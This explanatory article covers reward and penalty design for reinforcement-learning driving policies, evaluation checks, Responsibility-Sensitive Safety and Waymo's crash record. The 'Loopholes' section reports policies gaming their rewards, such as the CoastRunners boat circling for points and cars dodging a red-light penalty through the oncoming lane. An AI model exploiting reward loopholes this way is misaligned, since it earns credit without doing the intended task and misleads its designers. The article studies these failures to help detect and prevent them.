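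One remedy for a policy that stays put is an entropy bonus, which keeps it trying varied actions until it has reached the goal often enough to learn from it. Another is to end the trip at a collision without a penalty. Setting off then earns 0.05, compared with 0 for staying put, but a crash no longer scores lower than a harmless failure.

A policy that can already drive may still go too slowly, and *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) warns that a planner might crawl to avoid collisions. Its reward is the car's progress as a share of the expert's, or −1 if the car collides. A policy that drives at the expert's speed and crashes with probability q therefore scores 1 − 2q on average. One that covers half the distance and never crashes scores 0.5, so the slower policy scores higher only if the faster one crashes more than 25% of the time. If a crash scored −10 instead, the slower policy would score higher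 whenever the faster one crashed more than about 4.5% of the time.

An evaluator can recognise over-caution when a car makes little progress along its route and other road users hit it more often. Waymo's BC-SAC showed both signs, and covered 88% of the distance that human drivers did. Another sign is that heavier penalties stop reducing failures. Sisask and colleagues trained driving models with random penalties. Models with very low penalties for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum did not change how often they left it.

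*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found something similar with a single network that could drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, depending on the reward weights it received as input. In traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the cautious style had no fewer collisions than the normal one. It was also less comfortable, because its low speed limit and large following distance made the car constantly adjust its speed.

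Caution can also produce a standoff. The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained got stuck in 17% of their CARLA scenarios. In some cases, the car pulled into the opposite lane to pass and met an oncoming vehicle. Both braked, and neither moved out of the way.

A car can also stop because of a perception error rather than an excessive penalty. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher et al., 2026) trained a policy in a simplified simulator and used it to drive two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 kilometres on a test track without human intervention. On its last lap, one vehicle stopped at a gap it had driven through on the lap before, probably because rain and poor light led the perception system to report obstacles that left too little room. To tell the two causes apart, an evaluator has to examine the input the policy received.

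### Getting a cautious car to move

The simplest remedy is a modest reward for progress, which recovered much of BC-SAC's lost distance. Designers can also penalise waiting. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021), a car on a merging lane of length L loses an amount proportional to

exp(−(x − L)²/10L)

at each step, where x is how far along the lane it has driven. With a 100-metre lane, this is 0.08 at the halfway point and 1 at the end, so the pressure to merge rises as the lane runs out. The study gave this term a weight of 4 and collisions a weight of 200. With five steps a second, ten seconds at the end of the lane would cost as much as a crash, which is the per-step trap again.

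*CORAL* (2026) combines an idle penalty with a bonus for reaching the goal. The bonus grows with the length of the route, except on the shortest routes. A fixed bonus would make long routes less attractive, because the car has more chances to crash on the way. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by several quality factors, each at least 0.1, so clumsy progress still earns some reward.

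Another remedy is to raise the penalties during training, as Knox and colleagues proposed. Steinecker and colleagues began with milder penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and rough driving, and raised them steadily over the first 2% of training, or about 20 million of their billion samples. They did this partly to keep the policy from learning to stay still. Their vehicles learned to drive, but the team didn't train a version without the gradual increase, so its contribution is unknown.

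*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) raises the penalties for collisions and leaving the road over the course of training, while lowering the reward for progress to zero. By then the cars should have learned to reach their goals, and they still receive a reward for arriving.

Changing the penalty during training makes it harder for the value network (the critic) to learn accurate estimates. An estimate learned when the crash penalty was 1 point is wrong once the penalty is 5. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as forcing the critic to fit noisy targets. If the penalty rises only during a short period at the start, as in *MILER*, the value network has most of the training left to adjust to the final penalty.

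Starting from an imitation policy avoids much of the problem, because the car can already set off and reach its destination. *MindDrive* (2025) added penalties one at a time to a model trained by imitation. A collision penalty raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points and left the overall driving score about the same. *MindDrive* also kept the model close to its starting behaviour during reinforcement learning, which worked better than PPO without that restriction.

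### Safe in simulation but strange to people

Cars trained by self-play need to coordinate only with each other. Sisask and colleagues built 63 situations in which one car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers hid the side road's yield line, the outcome changed in only one situation.

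The cars were just as unconventional around pedestrians. When someone was already walking over a crossing, the car stopped before the crossing in only 14% of cases. It drove across behind the pedestrian in 71% and in front of them in 15%. Either manoeuvre might well alarm a person who expects the car to stop, and they might react in ways the simulated pedestrians could not, because those followed fixed paths.

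Penalties for crashing do not determine which car should go first, and many sets of driving habits can avoid collisions equally well. The designer can add reward terms until the driving looks normal, or use human driving to choose among these habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* and measured how much human driving data it needed.

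They first trained a network by behaviour cloning on a small sample of Waymo's recordings, and then froze it. The researchers call this network the anchor. Next, they trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In every situation the policy met, they also penalised it for differing from the anchor, by 0.075 times

Σ_a τ(a|s) × log(τ(a|s) / π(a|s)),

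where τ is the anchor and π is the policy. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

Suppose the anchor waits at a junction with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. The sum is 0 for a policy with the same probabilities, 0.37 for one that chooses each action half the time, and 1.76 for one that goes 90% of the time. The policy can still depart from human habits when the gain in reward outweighs this penalty.

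The best-known version used 30 minutes of human driving, in 200 recordings of nine seconds each. Self-play supplied the equivalent of about 63 more years, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then tested the policy in 10,000 new scenes where everyone else repeated their recorded movements. The comparison policy had the same reward and amount of self-play, but no human data.

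| | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that the car caused | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Other collisions | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Road departures | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal with no collision or road departure | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Average distance ahead of or behind the human | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Average distance to the side of the human's path | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |

The human data cut the collisions that the car caused by two-thirds, but the share of trips without any failure hardly changed. Road departures rose, perhaps because of the simulator. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' actions in the simulator, rounded to the choices available to the policy, the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes. Collisions that the car didn't cause also became more common. Policies with human data took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds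 without it, which gave the replayed traffic more time to hit the car.

The severity of the crashes changed even more than their number. The policy without human data caused 213 collisions, and in 23% of them (about 50) the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. A policy with human data caused 62 collisions, and only 2% of them (about one) were that severe.

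In the videos, the policy trained without human data drives very fast, squeezes through narrow gaps and swerves around other vehicles. Discounting favors speed. The policy trained with human data keeps larger gaps and gives way at junctions.

The human data mostly helped the policy choose among the ways of driving that self-play could find. Thirty minutes of it did not teach the policy to drive, since the anchor trained on that data completed only 37% of the same scenes without a failure. Ten minutes was too little to guide the choice, and total collisions rose to 3.9%. With 30 hours they fell to 1.4%, although the car caused about as many collisions as it did with 30 minutes.

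In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the policy trained with 30 minutes of data caused collisions 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the policy trained without it. The improvement held in these harder scenes, but nobody has tested these policies on a real road.

### Loopholes

The progress rewards that stop a car from freezing can also lead it to drive in circles instead of finishing its route. If a car earns 1 point for every metre it drives, completing a one-kilometre route earns 1,000 points, while circling at 10 metres a second for five minutes earns 3,000. Knox and colleagues describe this kind of circling as a common loophole in reinforcement learning, a way to earn reward without doing what the designer wanted.

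Abouelazm and colleagues recommend measuring distance along the road towards the destination. Even then, if the program rewards forward movement and ignores backward movement, a car can drive the same ten metres repeatedly and earn 10 points each time. Deducting reward for moving backwards prevents this, as does rewarding only progress along road that the car has not yet covered.

The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course, but not for making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

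DeepMind (2020) points out that the reward for hitting targets changed which behaviour was best. Rewards of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell devised would have cancelled out over each circle. A penalty for crashing would probably not have been enough, because the boat could have kept circling while avoiding crashes. OpenAI suggested using human demonstrations, since nearly all human players would try to finish the race.

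Loopholes in driving are often less obvious. In work by Sisask and colleagues, cars avoided the red-light penalty by crossing the stop line in the oncoming lane. The researchers suggest also penalizing cars for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such loopholes and adjusted the reward.

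### Harms that carry no penalty

If a reward has no term for a particular harm, the car isn't penalized for causing it. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose rewards left out comfort. Knox and colleagues also name fuel use, wear on the vehicle, and effects on people outside it, such as pollution.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes a policy whose simpler reward left out comfort and lane position. On val14, the policy made adequate progress as often as the hand-written planner PDM-Closed, but its comfort score was 39 out of 100, compared with 95 for PDM-Closed. On InterPlan's harder scenes, its comfort score fell to 11. Crash and arrival rates alone would not have revealed the effect of this omission.

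The researchers improved comfort without changing the reward. They let PDM-Closed drive unless all 15 of its candidate plans would crash, leave the road or make no progress. In that case, the learned policy took over after a one-second simulation of its most likely actions. The combined system scored 92 for comfort on val14 and had fewer collisions than either planner alone.

Adding a penalty term for every harm may count some harms twice. For example, separate terms for collisions and repair costs would both penalize damage to the car. Some harms are also hard to define in code. Sisask and colleagues could not find a general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded at a line, and suggested learning this from human driving instead.

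An evaluator should therefore list the harms without looking at the reward function, then measure each one, because a list based on the reward function will have the same gaps.

### Tuning the reward until the car drives well

Most designers tune a reward by trial and error, which risks fitting it to their own test conditions. For example, a designer may tune the reward with short training runs and then use it in a much longer one, where the policy has time to find loopholes that the short runs did not reveal. Knox and colleagues add that tuning makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning it.

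They consider trial and error in reward design acceptable in two cases. A designer may adjust hints that are separate from the true reward, or may change the reward after realising that it leaves out something people care about. Changing the reward only because the current algorithm struggles alters the task to suit the algorithm.

Sometimes no penalty value works. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a penalty design that made the car stop too early. With lower thresholds, the car learned to break the rules while avoiding the penalty altogether. The developers instead placed an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever the light turned yellow or red or a pedestrian appeared. The car could then stop as it would behind real traffic.

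A sharp drop in performance in a second simulator is a sign that a reward or policy fits only the first. When Sisask and colleagues moved their cars to CARLA, where vehicles respond differently to the controls, early versions steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. They fixed this by varying the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the policy this information. The mismatch was in the physics rather than the reward, but testing in a second simulator can reveal either problem.

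### Five checks that an outsider can run

Someone who did not build the system can find many of these faults if they have the reward function, recordings of test trips and control over the simulated traffic.

1. Calculate the reward for a trip that crashes halfway, a car that stays parked and a trip that finishes. The scores should rise in that order, and the indifference point should be a crash rate that people would accept. The calculation needs the discount factor, the length of a time step and the rules for ending a trip. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely gave all of these along with the reward, so an outsider may have to ask.

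2. Report route progress beside the failure rate, because a combined score can hide a large difference. Two of Sisask and colleagues' models had driving scores of 30 and 29 on the same CARLA routes. The first covered 56% of the average route, and the second covered 84% but lost more points for infractions.

3. Separate collisions by fault, and publish both figures. In the study with 30 minutes of human data, Cornelisse and colleagues blamed the car if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards that vehicle. This rule clears a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. A rise in the second figure is therefore a reason to look for over-caution, even if the first one falls.

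4. Test the policy in traffic that it did not train with. On difficult scenes, the self-play policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* scored 59 out of 100 among copies of itself and 37 among replayed human drivers. The reverse can happen too. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained only against replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with such traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

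5. Pick out the trips that went badly by some standard other than the reward, such as a traffic violation or a viewer's judgement, and watch the ones with the highest rewards. For each, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the reward for the same trip with only the bad behaviour removed. If the corrected trip scores lower, the reward probably contains a loophole. A car that drives round a red light loses nothing for the violation and reaches its next reward sooner than one that waits, so its trip would score higher than the lawful version.

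## Why self-driving developers use penalties and what else they rely on

Developers use penalties for four main reasons, even though penalties can make a car freeze, exploit loopholes or drive in ways that alarm people. A crash does far more harm than a late arrival, recordings of human driving contain few serious failures, human drivers are an imperfect standard, and a program can detect many failures automatically. Companies also add checks outside the learned model, because penalties make crashes less likely but don't rule them out.

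### The case for penalties

Suppose a car can pull out now or wait 30 seconds for a larger gap. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, pulling out now saves about 17 cents. At the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for preventing a death, that saving justifies at most a one-in-70-million risk of a fatal crash. Training on successes only can't reflect how much worse a crash is than a delay, because it leaves out crashes and timeouts alike.

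This shows that a crash should count for far more than a delay. A developer could achieve that with a penalty, by training the car to copy only very careful drivers, or by stopping it from carrying out dangerous plans.

However, careful drivers supply few examples of danger. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, has more than 7 million miles of expert driving data, but its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* notes that a person can drive for years without meeting a particular dangerous combination of events. The rarity of these examples is a reason to use penalties only if the developer has a simulator or another source of failures.

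PlusAI also argues that training mainly on human data tends to reproduce expert human driving, and it wants its lorries to be safer than that. This is probably the weakest of the four reasons. Drunk and distracted drivers raise the human crash rate, so a model that faithfully copied a sober, attentive professional would already be safer than the average driver. Waymo (2026) assesses its cars against a simulated driver of this kind, called ReD, which represents how a careful and competent human avoids a crash. But if the recorded drivers take a second to react to a hazard, the model may learn to brake a second late, even though a computer could react sooner. A crash penalty would reward the faster reaction.

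Automatic detection of failures makes it practical to act on the other reasons for using penalties. A simulator knows the exact position of every vehicle, so it can detect a collision by checking whether two outlines overlap, without anyone watching the trip. The main AI model behind Waymo's system produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents as a source of verifiable feedback for reinforcement learning.

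### Failures that are hard to detect

Some dangerous driving involves no collision and breaks no simple rule. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a program that checks only for overlapping outlines would not flag driving past as dangerous. Waymo uses a model that links images with language to recognise such scenes and suggest another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that these models are too slow to control the car in real time.

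Waymo has built an AI model called the Critic to find driving problems that a simple check would miss. It reviews driving in simulation and on the road, and flags unsafe or unlawful behaviour as well as uncomfortable braking and jerky turns. This widens the range of failures that training can address, but the Critic's feedback can't discourage bad driving that it overlooks, and training may make the car too cautious if the Critic flags harmless driving.

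Waymo argues that without a good critic, its driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they could share a blind spot. If that model had learned to ignore a certain kind of road sign, the car might disobey the sign and the Critic might rate that as good driving.

It can also be hard to tell which car caused a failure. PlusAI describes a cautious driver who gets hit from behind after doing something lawful but unexpected. A program can easily detect the impact, but determining whether the cautious driving was reasonable is hard.

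### What companies have said about training

Waymo says it uses penalties. Its driving model practises in simulation with reinforcement learning and receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions". In a separate process, the Critic flags poor driving from real trips, and Waymo generates better versions of what the car did and adds them to the training data. This second process needs no penalty because it turns failures into good examples, much as DAgger does.

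Waymo used to rely heavily on imitating recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than its human drivers recorded. It also trains large "teacher" models that are too slow to run in a car, then trains smaller models to imitate them. A penalty that changed the teacher's behaviour could therefore change the car's behaviour too.

Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives the size of any penalty, a full list of penalized events, or the share of training that uses reinforcement learning. In a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues, Waymo researchers tried penalties for getting too close to other vehicles and to the road's edge, but the study doesn't establish that today's cars were trained with the same reward.

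PlusAI combines expert recordings with self-play. Its simulated drivers pursue their own goals under what the company calls strict constraints against deliberate collisions and leaving the road. PlusAI doesn't explain whether these constraints work through large penalties, through limits on what the simulated drivers can do, or both. Once the simulated drivers drive naturally, the company makes conflicts more common, for example by telling 60% of them to change lanes at the same time. The lorry's driving model then learns from the resulting merges and near misses, with a reward for safe, steady progress. PlusAI also says the safety of its driving is "moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash figures.

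Booher and colleagues at Nuro used reinforcement learning for a narrower task, choosing among paths that an imitation model proposed. In one example, the car learned to creep forward before crossing a road where traffic doesn't stop. They published this in July 2024, so Nuro's current system may differ.

NVIDIA's AlpaGym and Xiaomi's DriveZero also use reinforcement learning in simulation.

Companies also disagree about how much of the driving a single network should do. Tesla and Wayve are well known for end-to-end systems, which use one network to turn sensor data into driving decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo argues that its competitors' growing reliance on such systems is risky, because even the best AI models still produce false information and a car can't undo a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. The choice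 is separate from whether to use penalties, since a developer can train an end-to-end network with or without them.

### Why an average can't guarantee safety

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so small gains on many trips can outweigh a crash on one. Suppose an aggressive policy scores 0.01 points more per trip than a cautious one by overtaking more smoothly, but causes one extra crash per million trips. Over those million trips, it gains 10,000 points from smoother overtaking. If the penalty for a crash is 5,000 points, the aggressive policy still scores higher overall.

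A penalty above 10,000 would reverse the ranking, but such large, rare penalties make the average return very hard to measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the safety guarantee outside the learning process.

They proposed splitting the policy in two. The learned part sets goals, which they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. The second part, which isn't learned, then searches for a path over the next second that fits those goals.

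The search gives each path a penalty. If the car is supposed to give way, for example, it should reach the point where the two paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. If the other vehicle gets there after 0.4 seconds and the car after 0.6, the path is 0.3 seconds short of that margin and gets a penalty of 0.3. The search may still choose this path if it does well in other respects. However, it must reject any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position at that moment, no matter how fast or comfortable the path is.

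This split also makes training easier. If the second part prevents crashes, the learned part no longer needs an enormous crash penalty and can learn mostly from rewards for smooth, successful manoeuvres. The researchers tried the method on a double merge, where cars enter from both sides and many need to cross over. They trained the policy first by imitation, then improved it through self-play. They published videos but no crash rates, and described the work as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

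### A formula for following distance

The same researchers soon set out more complete rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash and leaves enough room for other people's reasonable mistakes. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. The model turns five common-sense principles into mathematics. A car shouldn't hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where it can't see well, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

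For the first principle, the researchers calculated how much room a car needs in the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes more gently. The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

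Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 5 and b_max is 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and 44.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 29 metres. If the response time were one second, the gap would be about 44 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has until the end of the response time to start braking at a rate of at least b_min, and it must continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The researchers prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. Each dangerous moment begins with just enough room to stop, so it ends without a collision. When several cars are nearby, the program calculates a limit on its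 own car's acceleration for each of them and obeys the strictest.

The choice of b_max determines how cautious the car is, much as the size of a penalty does. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 5 metres less, and the car behind may hit it. Allowing for infinitely hard braking would increase the gap to 54 metres, which the researchers say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set these values. An advantage of b_max over a penalty of 10,000 points is that it has a physical meaning, so engineers can check it by testing how hard cars brake.

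### Checking the model's plans

Companies can apply rules like these to a model's plans while the car is driving. In PlusAI's lorries, a learned planner produces several possible paths, and a separate safety layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and other basic problems. The lorry then follows the best path that meets the safety requirements. PlusAI doesn't explain what happens if no path meets them.

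Waymo also uses a layer that checks every path its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Unlike the planner that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, which is not learned, it could therefore pick up mistakes of its own in training.

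Penalties are still useful when a car has a checking layer. If the driving model often proposed dangerous paths, the layer would have to reject many of them, and the car might keep braking or get stuck. Penalties in training can make those proposals less common. But if the layer is active during training, it may prevent the crashes that would trigger the penalties. The developer could instead penalise the model each time the layer rejects a path.

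### What rules can miss

The proof behind the following-distance formula assumes that the car has accurate positions for everything around it. In the 72 km/h example, the safe gap is 29 metres. If the sensors report a gap of 35 metres when the true gap is 25, the program will treat a dangerous gap as safe. If they miss the vehicle ahead, the program won't apply the formula to it at all.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate cause of accidents. They propose using at least two independent systems to detect any object, so that one can detect what the other misses. They argue that developers would then need about 100,000 hours of recorded data, instead of a billion, to show that sensing is safe enough. This argument depends heavily on the systems failing independently, because a second system helps much less if heavy rain impairs both at once. Waymo gives bad weather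 as one reason for using radar alongside cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Rules also cover only what their designers have described. A formula for following distance won't keep a car out of a lane that workers have closed. A designer can add a rule for closed lanes, but the car must still recognise cones, signs and parked work vehicles as a closure.

Hard rules are still useful despite these objections, because they prevent some mistakes however the model behaves, which penalties can't guarantee. But that guarantee depends on the car's sensors being accurate and the rule's assumptions being correct, so hard rules alone can't guarantee safety on the road.

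### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most detailed public record of driverless travel. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers.

A fair comparison is difficult because operators of driverless cars must report even very minor contact, while people often don't report small crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles clearly or possibly met that standard.

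Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, so their caution has not led to other vehicles hitting them from behind more often than they hit human drivers. People had to judge each report by hand for the study, which Teoh and colleagues say won't be practical as fleets grow.

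Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's cars had about 3 of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the exact percentage is uncertain, but even 8 would have been a large improvement.

The two studies differ sharply on San Francisco. The IIHS figures for each city come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

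| Area | Fewer police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | Fewer injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 35% | 90% |
| All areas studied | 68% | 82% |

San Francisco shows the smallest improvement in the IIHS study and the largest in Waymo's. The studies count different kinds of crash, which may explain part of the gap, but the estimates for human drivers probably matter too. Waymo's own injury-crash rate is similar in all three cities, between 0.56 and 0.86 per million miles, while its estimate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is sensible because busy streets have more crashes, but it makes the result depend on the accuracy of the adjustment.

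Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The comparison with human drivers has other limits. The estimates for human drivers leave out freeways and include hardly any snow, and Waymo hasn't adjusted them for time of day. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The estimates also cover all human drivers, including drunk ones, so they don't show how the cars compare with a sober, careful person.

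Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, which is still too few to say much about deaths. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about three fatal crashes over that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and calculated that proving this would take about 30 billion miles. Waymo's total is less than 1% of that. Its record also combines many versions of its software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that the count must restart after any software change, since the change could introduce a new fault, but that is too strict because a small update leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged.

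### The freeway restriction

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles stopped Waymo from operating or testing its self-driving cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A fourth had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

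Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, so Waymo's earlier fixes were not enough. The new restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has solved the problem.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, although the order applied only to California, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was Waymo's second halt of the year. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway driving, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

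The restriction is consistent with the crash record. The estimates for human drivers in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to its crash count. Cars with a low crash rate can therefore still have a serious fault, especially one that rarely leads to a crash but could kill several people when it does.

The incidents also show why it matters which failures a developer penalises. A penalty for collisions alone would not discourage a car from driving through a closure without hitting anything. A penalty for entering closed lanes might, if the simulator included realistic closures and the car could recognise them. Waymo hasn't published enough about its training to show whether the cause was a missing penalty, a perception error or something else.

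### Why crash records can't isolate the effect of penalties

Waymo's crash record reflects its whole service, and any part of that service could have prevented crashes. The cars use cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. Their driving model learned from human driving, from corrected mistakes and from rewards and penalties, and a separate layer checks its plans. Waymo also decides where the cars may go. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies before major software updates or expansions into new areas.

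Suppose a driving model would cause ten crashes per million miles on its own, and a checking layer prevents 95% of them, leaving 0.5 crashes per million miles. A better model that would cause only one crash per million miles, with a layer that prevents half of them, would have the same record. The same crash rate can therefore come mostly from the checking layer or mostly from the model's training.

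The types of crash that Waymo's cars avoid are only weak evidence that penalties make them safer. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers. Penalising collisions in training could explain this, but so could sensors that see in every direction and a driver that never gets tired.

A developer could find out how much the checking layer contributes by recording how often it rejects a plan, then simulating what would have happened if the car had followed that plan. To measure the effect of penalties, the developer would also have to compare models trained with and without them, in simulation and with the layer switched off. Public road tests of the model trained without penalties would put people at risk.
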